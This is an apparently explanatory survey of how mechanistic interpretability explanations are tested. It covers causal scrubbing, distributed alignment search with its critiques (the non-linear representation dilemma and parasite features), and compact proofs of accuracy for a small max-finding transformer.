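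*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this explanation on a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The researchers chose tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's loss there was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads ran on an unrelated text. This difference of 0.053 is what the hypotheses had to recover. The researchers tested the query, key and value separately and then all together:

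| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: query and value use only the token itself, key uses only the previous-token head | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Matches on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact for query and key | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
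| Replaces three of those heads with a simple rule for the query, and goes back to averages for the key | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds special cases for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The simple hypothesis did much worse as a whole than any of its parts. When the Redwood researchers described the experiment to some of the people who did the original work on induction heads, those people guessed the score roughly correctly. They evidently knew that the simple explanation left a lot out.

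The fourth version has the highest score but explains less than the fifth, because it includes four heads without explaining what they do. Three of them mostly attend to earlier copies of the current token. In the first layer, a copy holds the same information as the token itself, so the fifth version treats these heads as if they attended only to the current token. This simple description of the three heads lowers the score by five percentage points.

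The last version recovers another three percentage points by adding a list of exceptions for the previous-token head, which behaves unusually around quotation marks, after "a" or "an", and at "to" or a full stop. Three percent of 0.053 nats is about 0.0023 bits saved per prediction. If the list took 100 bits to write down, it would reduce the total description length only after roughly 44,000 predictions.

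Even the final hypothesis mostly describes which tokens and heads the information comes from. Its nodes stand for whole activations rather than for properties that a person could name. The 89 percent is therefore a score for a description of where information flows, plus a few rules.

### How a false hypothesis can pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* says that the scrubbed loss should ideally track how accurate a hypothesis is. This can fail because a swap sometimes improves performance. The Redwood researchers give the example of a model that is asked for the last binary digit of a scrambled number, which it cannot work out. Half the questions are easy, worth 2 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The rest are hard, worth 10 and −20. Saying "I don't know" scores 0. The model sensibly guesses on the easy questions and passes on the hard ones, averaging 0.25 points.

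Under the false hypothesis that the model outputs its guess on easy questions and the right answer on hard ones, scrubbing may replace a hard question whose answer is 1 with any question for which the hypothesized output is 1. Half of these are easy questions on which the model guessed 1, so half the time the scrubbed model gets a hard question right and earns 10 points. This raises its overall average to about 2.6. A hypothesis containing this error could also omit something the model relies on and still match the original score, because the two errors would cancel.

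Something similar happened with the bracket classifier, where an early version of the hypothesis about head 2.1 recovered 77 percent. The researchers then split that head's input into separate terms and drew each from a different string. This made the hypothesis more specific, which should make it harder to satisfy, but the score rose to 84 percent. They did not accept the gain as legitimate, because mixing the strings had diluted a signal for "unbalanced" that the hypothesis left out.

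The researchers propose fixing this with an adversary, a second person who may add any structure to the hypothesis. A swap is then allowed only if both the original hypothesis and the adversary's version permit it. If an addition changes the score a lot, the original left out something important. In the bracket case, the adversary would require all the terms to come from the same string, which brings the score back to 77 percent. The remedy is incomplete because the researchers had no way to combine two hypotheses that divide the network into incompatible graphs.

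A hypothesis can also pass by allowing hardly any swaps. If the property at every node is the entire input, each part can be replaced only with itself, and the hypothesis recovers 100 percent even though it explains nothing. The Redwood researchers prefer the more specific of two hypotheses when all else is equal. They considered limiting how far each hypothesis may restrict the swaps, but did not work out the details.

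The scores also depend on the choice of inputs. The induction scores fall when evaluated on all tokens, and the bracket scores exclude the tricky strings that were part of the training data. If two properties always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which of them a head detects. Asiaee argues that any such score is an average over a stated set of inputs and a stated set of interventions, and that changing either set changes the claim. Similarly, the Redwood researchers describe a test on selected tokens as a test of a weaker hypothesis that makes no prediction about the other tokens.

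The last objection is that scrubbing may put the network in a state it would never otherwise reach. The researchers chose resampling partly to avoid this, since a part may never produce a zero or its average value. Replacing a part's output with zeros can also trigger backups like the ones in GPT-2 small, which makes the part look useless. The network does produce each resampled value on some input, but values from 51 strings may never occur together. The researchers accept that some of the usual correlations have to be preserved, which is one reason the left-out parts feeding into the same node share one input. They say they are not sure which correlations matter.

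In *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) ask how well the network could have performed without a component. They require the component's replacement value to hold no information about the current input. Resampling meets that requirement, but the resampled value still holds information about some other input, and later layers may act on it. Part of the damage can therefore come from misleading the network rather than depriving it of information.

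### Comparison with other tests

*Causal Abstraction* uses interchange interventions to test whether the network's output changes as the explanation predicts. Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave performance unchanged, and never compares the network's output with a prediction from the explanation. It therefore tests whether the hypothesis sorts inputs into the right groups, but not what the network does with each group. Describing a head as signalling "balanced" when it signals "unbalanced" would not change the groups, so it would not change the score.

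ACDC, the automated circuit search from the previous case, drew on causal scrubbing but doesn't need a hypothesis about what the connections carry. Both methods are slow on large networks because ACDC tests so many connections and causal scrubbing follows every path from output to input.

Variengien, who had helped find the indirect-object circuit, used causal scrubbing to test it. He kept the circuit's heads, separated by query, key, value and position, along with all the MLPs. For every other path, he used a sentence with the same template but different names as input. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later called the results for that circuit mediocre.

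### Later use

Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months after publishing causal scrubbing, and Shlegeris says the method helped persuade them to stop. In a later review he argued that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any network beyond toy size, and that he no longer expected anyone to. He wrote that few others had adopted the method because it is annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and the field was not very interested in checking faithfulness. A reply to his review listed several successful uses on very small networks, including one in which the explanation of modular addition held up quite well.

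In another comment, written some months after publication, a team member said he had realised that he did not know what loss-recovered scores like 20 or 50 percent meant. This is a more serious problem for the method than its lack of users. He proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network, and using loss recovered only to search for candidate explanations.

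No single test has replaced causal scrubbing. The 2024 survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* found that most interpretability studies still used ad hoc evaluations, the problem Redwood set out to solve. In 2026 Asiaee listed causal scrubbing as an intervention test alongside interchange interventions, activation patching and circuit ablation. Newer work, such as that of Asiaee and of Shi and colleagues, tends to add statistical guarantees to these simpler tests.

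## Comparing prices and carrying digits: matching a network to an algorithm

To run an interchange intervention, a researcher has to know which activations hold each of the algorithm's variables. A language model has thousands of activations per token, too many to work this out by inspection, so researchers train a second function to find the right ones. This approach produced a neat explanation of how a large language model follows an instruction, but critics have since used it to match algorithms to networks that do not run them.

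### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed system, such as a network N, and a simpler one, such as an algorithm A. It needs two translations. The first, τ, turns a state of the network into values for the algorithm's variables. The second, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. A is an abstraction of N if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

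τ(state of N after i) = state of A after ω(i)

When a network matches an algorithm, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this relation to define what it means for any system, including a brain, to implement an algorithm. In practice, researchers usually check a weaker version, in which they swap in only values that occur on real inputs and compare only the final outputs.

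The strictest form of causal abstraction gives each variable its own group of neurons, but trained networks usually spread information over overlapping sets of neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network stores a variable in their sum and something unrelated in their difference. On the base input the activations are 3 and 1, so the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. On the source input they are 2 and 6, so the sum is 8 and the difference is −4. Replacing either neuron's base activation with its source activation changes both the sum and the difference. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one coordinate depends only on the sum and the other only on the difference. We can then replace the first coordinate with its source value and rotate back, which gives activations of 5 and 3, with the source's sum of 8 and the base's difference of 2.

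The rotation in this example is an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations so that separate coordinates hold separate variables. Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation from data. It starts with a random rotation, swaps the chosen coordinates between pairs of inputs, and compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's after the matching swaps. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch, while the network's weights stay fixed. The final score is the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

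The rotation can make a large difference. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (both pairs match or neither does). Researchers found no group of neurons that behaved like the variable "the first pair matches", but they found a rotated direction that did.

### Four algorithms for a price question

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter, instruction-following version of the LLaMA language model. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, and then gave a price. All the amounts were below 10 dollars, and the two bounds were between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart because Alpaca made too many errors outside that range. Within it, Alpaca answered 85 percent of the questions correctly.

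Wu and colleagues wrote down four algorithms that would always give the right answer:

- Left boundary: check whether the price is above the lower bound, then do the rest in one step.
- Left and right boundary: check each bound separately, and say yes if the price passes both checks.
- Midpoint distance: find the midpoint of the bounds, and say yes if the price is no further from it than half the distance between the bounds.
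- Bracket identity: store the two bounds together as one interval, and check whether the price falls inside it.

The algorithms' outputs are identical, but swaps can distinguish them. Suppose a base question has bounds of 2.00 and 6.00 and a price of 1.00, and a source question has bounds of 3.00 and 8.00 and a price of 9.50. The right answer to both is no, because the first price is too low and the second is too high. Copying the source's value for "the price is above the lower bound" into the base should change the answer to yes, because the base price is already below the upper bound. Copying the source's midpoint or interval instead leaves the answer at no, since 1.00 is too far from 5.50 and is not between 3.00 and 8.00.

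| Algorithm | Variable swapped | Predicted answer | Best score | Score with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Above the lower bound? | Yes | 0.85 or higher | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Above the lower bound? | Yes | 0.85 or higher | about 0.50 |
| | Below the upper bound? | No | | |
| Midpoint distance | Midpoint | No | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The interval | No | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |

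The original method requires the researcher to decide in advance how many coordinates to swap. Alpaca has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so trying every number was impractical. Wu and colleagues used training to choose the number too. They gave each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that set how much of it came from the source, and gradually pushed the weights towards 0 or 1. They searched seven of the 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. They ran each search from three random starting points and kept the best result.

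"Interpretability at Scale" concluded that Alpaca checks the price against both bounds. This algorithm and the left-boundary algorithm both matched Alpaca's own accuracy, so the scores give no reason to prefer one over the other. The two are compatible, because a network that makes both checks also makes the first one. The algorithm with two checks describes more of what the network does.

The rejected algorithms did better than chance. A score of 0.72 becomes about 0.48 when rescaled so that 0 is the score for a random rotation and 1 is Alpaca's own accuracy. These algorithms may partly match because the bounds help determine whether the price passes each check, so a swap aimed at the interval can pick up some of the same information. The search began at the price, so it doesn't rule out that Alpaca stores the interval at an earlier token.

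Wu and colleagues report that the alignment held when they changed the inputs and the instructions. A rotation of 4,096 coordinates has 16.8 million numbers that are adjusted during training to make the network agree with the algorithm, so the alignment could have fit only the cases used in training.

### Swaps through a dormant direction

A swap can also produce the predicted output by a route the network never normally uses. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Makelov and others demonstrated this in 2024. The effect requires two directions in a layer's activations. One separates the inputs into two groups but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning that it stays the same on ordinary inputs but would change the output if activated.

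Suppose the first coordinate is −1 for one group of inputs and 1 for the other, while the dormant coordinate is always 0. The base is then (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0). Swapping the first coordinate doesn't change the output, and swapping the second doesn't even change the activations. But swapping along the diagonal between them moves the base to (0, 1), which activates the dormant coordinate and changes the output. The diagonal then seems to hold a variable that the network uses, although neither coordinate holds one.

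All five researchers behind the Alpaca study and two others wrote a reply to Makelov's group, which had also included one of the five, Geiger. They argued that a swap isn't flawed just because it includes a direction with no effect on the output. An earlier layer may write a variable along one direction while later layers read only part of it. In the example, if the network itself put one group at (−1, −1) and the other at (1, 1), the diagonal would be the right direction to swap, even though the output depends only on the second coordinate.

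The reply seems right about this. The two situations differ in whether the second coordinate carries the variable on ordinary inputs, which a researcher can check by looking at the activations before any swap. The illusion is a reason to add this check, but it does not show that distributed alignment search fails in general.

### Any network matches any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the alignment map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when it can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, in the weaker sense that uses only swaps from real inputs, provided that five assumptions hold:

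1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always have different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one setting of the activations that produces it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

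Roughly, the second assumption means that the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can compute any variable of any algorithm from them. The third means that, after a swap, the map can always send the result to activations that produce the required answer. The map therefore performs the computation that the network was supposed to perform.

The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. The group proved that, ignoring rounding, the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random starting weights. The third can fail in theory when a model's final layer is too small for its vocabulary, but they cite evidence that this rarely prevents a model from producing a word.

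Sutter and colleagues also trained some of these maps, since proving that a map exists does not show that anyone can find it. For the non-linear maps they used reversible networks, whose layers can be undone exactly. One test used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". The non-linear maps reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on models that still had random weights.

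These models had learned nothing about names or sentences. They also violate the fifth assumption, so the result extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, a map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage of training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and a rotation came close to perfect only once the model had finished training.

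Another experiment casts doubt on conclusions about where a network stores a variable. In small networks that compared two pairs of objects, the variables were easy to find with rotations in the first layers but much harder to find in the third. With non-linear maps, the scores were almost perfect at every layer. From the rotation results alone, one would ordinarily conclude that the variables were no longer present in a usable form by the third layer.

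Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only rotations assume that networks store variables along straight directions and may miss any stored another way, but if they allow every map, they can match a network to any algorithm. The definition gives no principled way to choose between these extremes. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an older debate about probes, also never settled, in which the concern was that a complex enough probe could learn a property itself instead of finding it in the network.

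It is still unclear how much a researcher loses by using only rotations. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention a small recurrent network that stores each input symbol's identity as a direction and its position as the size of the activation, so no rotation separates the symbols at different positions. But Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. If that remains true, restricting the search to linear maps is a reasonable choice for language models.

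Even then, a high score may partly reflect what the map has learned. On the indirect-object task, rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that the map may have learned part of the task. Some scores in the Alpaca study were also above the model's accuracy, and Wu and colleagues suggest that a swap can put the model in a better state than it would have reached by itself. The score does not distinguish between these explanations.

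### From gender to verb number

*Parasite Features*, by some of the same researchers as the dilemma paper, shows that linear maps can go wrong too. A parasite feature links a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. The steering direction can be one the network uses all the time, unlike the dormant direction in the earlier example.

The group begins with a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which the verb is singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". A competent English language model should not contain this rule. Suppose we add a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, with no outgoing connections, so that the model behaves exactly as before. An alignment map can still combine this neuron with the model's direction for grammatical number,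 and swapping values along the combined direction makes the subject's gender change the verb.

Real models do not need the extra neuron, because they already have directions that separate men from women. To see how the link works, write the result of swapping one coordinate of a linear map as

h′ = h(base) + [r · (h(source) − h(base))] × w

Here h stands for a layer's activations. The map reads the difference between the two inputs along the direction r and writes a change along w. For a rotation, r and w are the same unit vector. Other invertible linear maps can read along one direction and write a larger change along another.

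Suppose the gender coordinate is within 0.05 of −1 for men and of 1 for women. All the subjects are singular, so the number coordinate is −2, and the model chooses a plural verb when this coordinate is above 1. Replacing a man with a woman changes the gender coordinate by about 2. A rotation can transfer at most half of this change to the number coordinate, which raises it to about −1 and leaves the verb singular. A linear map can transfer twice the change, which raises the number coordinate to about 2 and makes the verb plural. With the same map, replacing one man with another adds at most 0.2 to the number coordinate, so the verb stays singular, as the false rule predicts.

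Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind exists whenever

gap ÷ spread > (reach + threshold) ÷ (2 × separation)

The threshold is how far along the steering direction the activations must be to fix the output. The gap is the smallest distance between an ordinary activation and that threshold, and the reach is the furthest that ordinary activations extend along that direction. Along the direction that separates the groups, the spread is the largest difference within a group, and the separation is how far each group stays from the midpoint. In the example, the left side is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 and the right side is 3 ÷ 1.9, or about 1.6, so the condition holds easily.

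They prove a similar result for rotations, but under stricter conditions, so rotations are safer but not completely safe. The separation has to be greater than the reach plus the threshold. In the example, it would have to be more than 3, but it is only 0.95.

To look for the false rule in a real model, they trained maps on Pythia 1B. These maps rotated the activations, then applied a further linear map to just two of the coordinates. With these maps, gender controlled the verb strongly on held-out sentences, more strongly than with a rotation alone. In GPT-2 medium, plain rotations did about as well as the larger class of maps, possibly because rotations found parasite features there too, though the group did not test this.

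They also found a way to see the parasite by moving test sentences to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recording how the output changed. Masculine and feminine subjects separated along one diagonal, while the verb changed from singular to plural along the other. When they did the same for the genuine rule that singular subjects take singular verbs, the sentences already lay in the region that produced their own verb form. In a faithful feature, the direction that separates the inputs aligns with the direction that changes the output.

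### The carry in Llama 3.1 8B

Nobody would propose the gender rule as an explanation, so finding it does no harm. The group's second case comes from MIB, a 2025 benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, which includes a plausible algorithm for adding two-digit numbers. The algorithm adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and records in a carry-one variable whether the ones digits sum to more than 9. If they do, it adds 1 to the sum of the tens digits.

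The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so copying the carry from the second sum into the first should turn 91 into 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99 percent of such sums right, but researchers using rotations had failed to find the carry in it. Sutter and colleagues found it with their slightly larger class of maps, and got the best results at layer 20. If they had stopped there, they would have had good evidence that the model computes a carry at that layer.

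They then trained maps for nine algorithms that make no sense, in which the carry changed the answer by some number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. All nine scored at least 96.6 percent. Because the method can make the carry add 3 as easily as 10, it gives no reason to believe that the model uses the carry to add 10. The plane of the two coordinates had the same crossed pattern as in the gender case.

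They also removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found. Accuracy on the sums fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12 percent, plus or minus 0.13. The subspace may have mattered slightly, but far less than it would if it were the model's only record of the carry. With random digits, 45 of the 100 pairs of ones digits require a carry, so a model that lost that record and always assumed no carry would get almost half the sums wrong.

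The ablation is not conclusive, because networks can compensate for removed parts, as GPT-2's backup heads do on the indirect-object task. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result strong evidence rather than proof. The nonsense algorithms are more persuasive, because compensation can't explain why they pass. The model may still compute a carry somewhere, perhaps storing it in a non-linear form that these maps cannot find. The experiment shows only that this particular match was not evidence of a carry.

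### An old argument about computation

Philosophers have had a similar argument about physical objects. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a computation requires only a mapping from physical states to computational states, then implementing one is trivial. A rock passes through a series of distinct states, and someone can label these with the steps of any program. David Chalmers and others replied that the mapping must also preserve causal structure. The object must have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, and those parts must affect each other in the matching way, including in situations that did not happen.

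Causal abstraction makes this reply precise, but the 2025 theorem shows that the problem comes back. Geiger and colleagues call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument, because it applies to a definition that already includes causes and interventions. They accept the argument. On their view, a network does implement every algorithm that some alignment map can match to it, since someone can use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms, but most of these matches lack explanatory value.

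They illustrate this with a task that compares two pairs of objects. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. A different circuit could check the first pair but work out the final answer directly from all four objects, with no part recording whether the second pair matches. If the final answer is yes, the second pair matches exactly when the first does, and if it is no, the second pair matches exactly when the first does not. An alignment map can therefore calculate the missing variable, which makes the circuit an implementation of the obvious algorithm. Geiger and colleagues accept this, but allow that one might not want to explain the circuit's success that way.

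They think a good explanation must also predict what the system will do on untested inputs, and perhaps after further training. A child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by the obvious algorithm should also manage pairs of arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. They cite work by Huang and others showing that variables found with linear maps help predict how models behave on new versions of a task. A new version of the price question, for example, might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. A contrived map that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to carry over to such cases.

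This explains well what is wrong with the match to an untrained network. But it also means that a perfect score no longer shows that an algorithm explains anything, which is most of the critics' practical point. Geiger and colleagues are too optimistic when they say that Sutter's group found the required maps strikingly difficult to learn, even with reversible networks of several layers. That was true of one algorithm for comparing pairs, which stayed at around 50 percent. On the indirect-object task, reversible networks learned perfect maps for models with random weights.

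### Added checks

The simplest safeguard is to limit the map. Sutter and colleagues advised in 2025 that researchers who have reason to expect linear storage should use linear maps, and that others will have to weigh the map's complexity against its accuracy. One way is to count the map in the explanation's description length. This would penalise a large reversible network heavily, but would do little against parasite features. Swapping one coordinate of a rotation in Llama 3.1 8B depends on a single direction, or 4,096 numbers. A parasite feature needs one direction to read and another to write, so it needs about twice as many numbers, which is still very few for a model of this size. An easier precaution is to try the same class of maps on algorithms that are certainly false, as the group did with the carry.

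Testing on held-out inputs reveals when a map has memorised its training examples. When Sutter's group used different names for training and testing on the indirect-object task, the non-linear map's score fell sharply. But parasite features can also pass this test. In another experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a map made the topic of a review, food or entertainment, control whether the model called the review positive or negative. It worked on nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, raising the probability of the intended label relative to the other by a factor of 37 on average. The new words still belonged to the same two topics, so a map that had found a direction for topic still worked on them. A more demanding test would change the form of the task, as the currency example does.

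Necessity tests check whether the network depends on the activations that the map identifies. A successful swap shows only that changing those activations can control the output. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that an intervention supports the claim that it changes a behaviour under the tested conditions, but does not identify *the* mechanism behind that behaviour. Ablation adds evidence about how the network normally operates, but only if the network can perform the task, so Sutter's group could not apply it to the gender rule.

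The last check is whether the altered activations are realistic. According to *Parasite Features*, Grant and others distinguish swaps that harmlessly move the network along directions with no effect on the output from swaps that activate pathways it does not normally use. Comparing activations after a swap with those on ordinary inputs should expose a dormant direction. This comparison is less reliable for parasite features, because a swap on a sentence with a feminine subject may leave the network in a state it often reaches with plural subjects. That state is normal for the network but wrong for the sentence, so researchers need to compare it with the states that similar sentences produce.

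## Finding the largest number: scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions measure how faithful an explanation is, but not how much it simplifies. A full trace of the network's computation is therefore a perfect explanation by these tests, as Jason Gross points out in the slides *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes scoring an explanation by using it to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some number. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both. In episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Gross describes such proofs as a way to measure how much an interpretation compresses.

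### The network and its mechanism

The test case was a small transformer that reads K numbers and outputs the largest. In the main experiments, K was 4 and the numbers ranged from 0 to 63. The researchers trained 151 networks, each with one attention head and no MLP, from different random seeds. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92 percent over all 16.8 million possible sequences.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4. In the sequence 49, 50, 49, 49, the 50 gets 3.4 ÷ (3.4 + 3), or about 53 percent, of the attention, slightly more than the three 49s together. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7. This matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01 percent of sequences.

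### Turning the explanation into a guarantee

Each proof has two parts. One is a program, C, that reads the network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights at all,

C(weights) ≤ accuracy of the network with those weights

The argument is short compared with the list of weights, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the amount of arithmetic needed to run C. The proof's tightness is the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy.

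A researcher who has misunderstood the mechanism still can't prove anything false, because the program reads the network's real weights. A bad explanation leads to a low guarantee. In causal scrubbing, two mistakes could cancel and raise the score, but here the program gives every unexplained part the most damaging values possible. The guarantee measures agreement with the right answers rather than with the network's own answers, but these networks are almost always right, and the method also works with other measures of performance.

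At one extreme, proving that accuracy is at least zero takes no computation. At the other, the brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence to get the exact accuracy. For sequences of K numbers, with v possible numbers and d activations per token, the computation this takes grows as v^(K+1) × K × d, so each extra number in the sequence multiplies it by more than 64.

A much cheaper proof uses part of the explanation:

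1. Separate the network into attention scores, copying, and a direct path from the last number to the output, and work out in advance what each number contributes to each.
2. Check only sequences with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. The head outputs a weighted average, so a mixture of distracting numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them alone. For 10, 50, 30, 20, the simplified versions keep 50 as the largest number and 20 as the last, and never contain both 10 and 30.
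3. Assume the worst possible order, since order has little effect.
4. Count a sequence as correct only if the network passes on all its simplified versions.

This leaves at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of three numbers, and for each one the program tries the possible numbers of copies. The amount of arithmetic grows as v³K², so K is no longer in the exponent. For K = 4, this cubic proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than brute force and still guarantees 95.3 percent accuracy on average.

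The researchers trained another 604 networks on longer sequences, some with a larger range of numbers. For sequences of 20 numbers (K = 20), brute force would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4 percent accuracy on average.

### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof, and 100 variants that rely on more of the explanation to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. For example, because attention grows with a number's size, these variants can treat all numbers far enough below the largest as one group and consider only its most harmful member.

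| Proof, for K = 4 | Cost grows as | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(K+1)Kd | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | v³K² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | v²K² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | v²K² + v²d | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Attention scores simplified to one pattern | v²K² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
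| The same, with a cheaper check on the remainder | v²K² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The last column measures how much the proof leaves unexplained. It counts the values that someone still has to compute after accepting the proof's assumptions about structure. Brute force assumes nothing, so it has to compute 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million sequences, or 2³⁰ values in total. Proofs that left less unexplained tended to be shorter, a correlation the researchers call suggestive.

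The amount of computation stops falling near the bottom of the table because every proof still has to verify that the head copies numbers, which contributes the term v²d. The researchers found no efficient way to verify this, and suspect that this is partly because they don't fully understand how the network copies.

The averaging trick doubles the guarantee with almost no extra computation. Suppose one part of the network adds 10 to a score for large numbers and nothing for small ones. Another part subtracts 10 for large numbers and nothing for small ones, but its effect can vary by 1 in either direction. The total never falls below −1. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 − 11 = −11, because it treats the same number as both small and large. The trick moves the second part's average effect into the first part before taking the worst cases, which gives 0 − 1 =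 −1. It works when a researcher knows which quantities hardly vary, so it uses some understanding of the network. But a guarantee of 35 percent can evidently result from clumsy algebra as well as from a poor explanation.

To test whether more faithful explanations give tighter bounds, the researchers examined proofs that replace the whole table of attention scores with a single pattern, in which scores depend only on the size of the number attended to. This pattern was on average about 620 times stronger than the next strongest in the table, but the ratio varied between networks, and the bounds were tighter where the ratio was higher. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41 percent of the variation in tightness, and for 22 to 42 percent in the additional networks.

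Across all the strategies together, the relation reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, which usually loses something even when the explanation is good. A fair comparison therefore needs either proofs of similar length or a plot of tightness against length, on which a better explanation allows a tighter bound at the same length or a shorter proof at the same tightness.

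### Small errors in a worst-case bound

The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Simplifying the finished table leaves only a small error, but multiplying the matrices is itself expensive. A shorter proof would simplify each matrix first and then limit the combined error. For two matrices A and B, one such limit is

largest difference within a row of AB ≤ largest value, over the rows r of A, of Σₖ |Aᵣₖ| × (largest difference within row k of B)

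The absolute value discards the signs, so errors can no longer cancel. If a row of A is (1, −1) and both rows of B are (3, 0), the true product is (0, 0), whose entries don't differ, but the formula gives 3 + 3 = 6. Each further matrix adds more slack. In one such calculation, the exact figure was about 1.8, while applying the formula matrix by matrix gave about 97. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately, the guarantee was worthless.

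They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors fail to build up in a network. If so, "the rest is noise" may be a true and sufficient description of the leftover parts, but a proof still has to rule out every way the noise could combine into a large error. A long proof or a loose bound is then weak evidence against the explanation.

### Heuristic explanations

Gross and colleagues suggest arguing about typical cases instead of the worst case. If 100 independent errors of size 0.1 have random signs, their sum could be as large as 10 but will usually be around 1. These heuristic arguments assume that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a relation, and anyone can then revise the conclusion. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of π's digits to be zeros, though nobody has proved it, because nobody has found a reason for any other proportion.

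The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the compact-proofs work, produced a heuristic estimate for the same kind of network. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them, and it came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. Unlike a proof, however, the estimate doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy, and the true accuracy may be lower if the researcher has overlooked a relation between the errors.

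The centre also proposed a score for such explanations, measured in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains once one has it

Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that returns TRUE for all 256 settings of its eight inputs. With no explanation, these outputs carry 256 bits of surprise. Pointing out that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit, and a random OR returns TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the total falls to 1 + 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 107 bits. Pointing out that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other half brings the total to 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

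Surprise accounting closely resembles description length, but it also has to account for why this particular circuit behaves as it does. The shortest description of the circuit's outputs, "always TRUE", doesn't explain that. Both measures share a weakness, which is that they depend on the choice of language. The OR gate adds 1 bit only if AND and OR were the only possible gates and equally likely. The centre's researchers acknowledge that this choice is somewhat arbitrary and that they have not solved the problem.

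### Other networks

The networks in these proofs had no MLP, though most networks have one. Yip and colleagues extended the method to an MLP when they proved bounds on the integration error in modular addition, and Wilson Wu and colleagues extended it to networks that combine elements of other mathematical groups. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that these studies obtained informative bounds and that more detailed explanations gave better ones.

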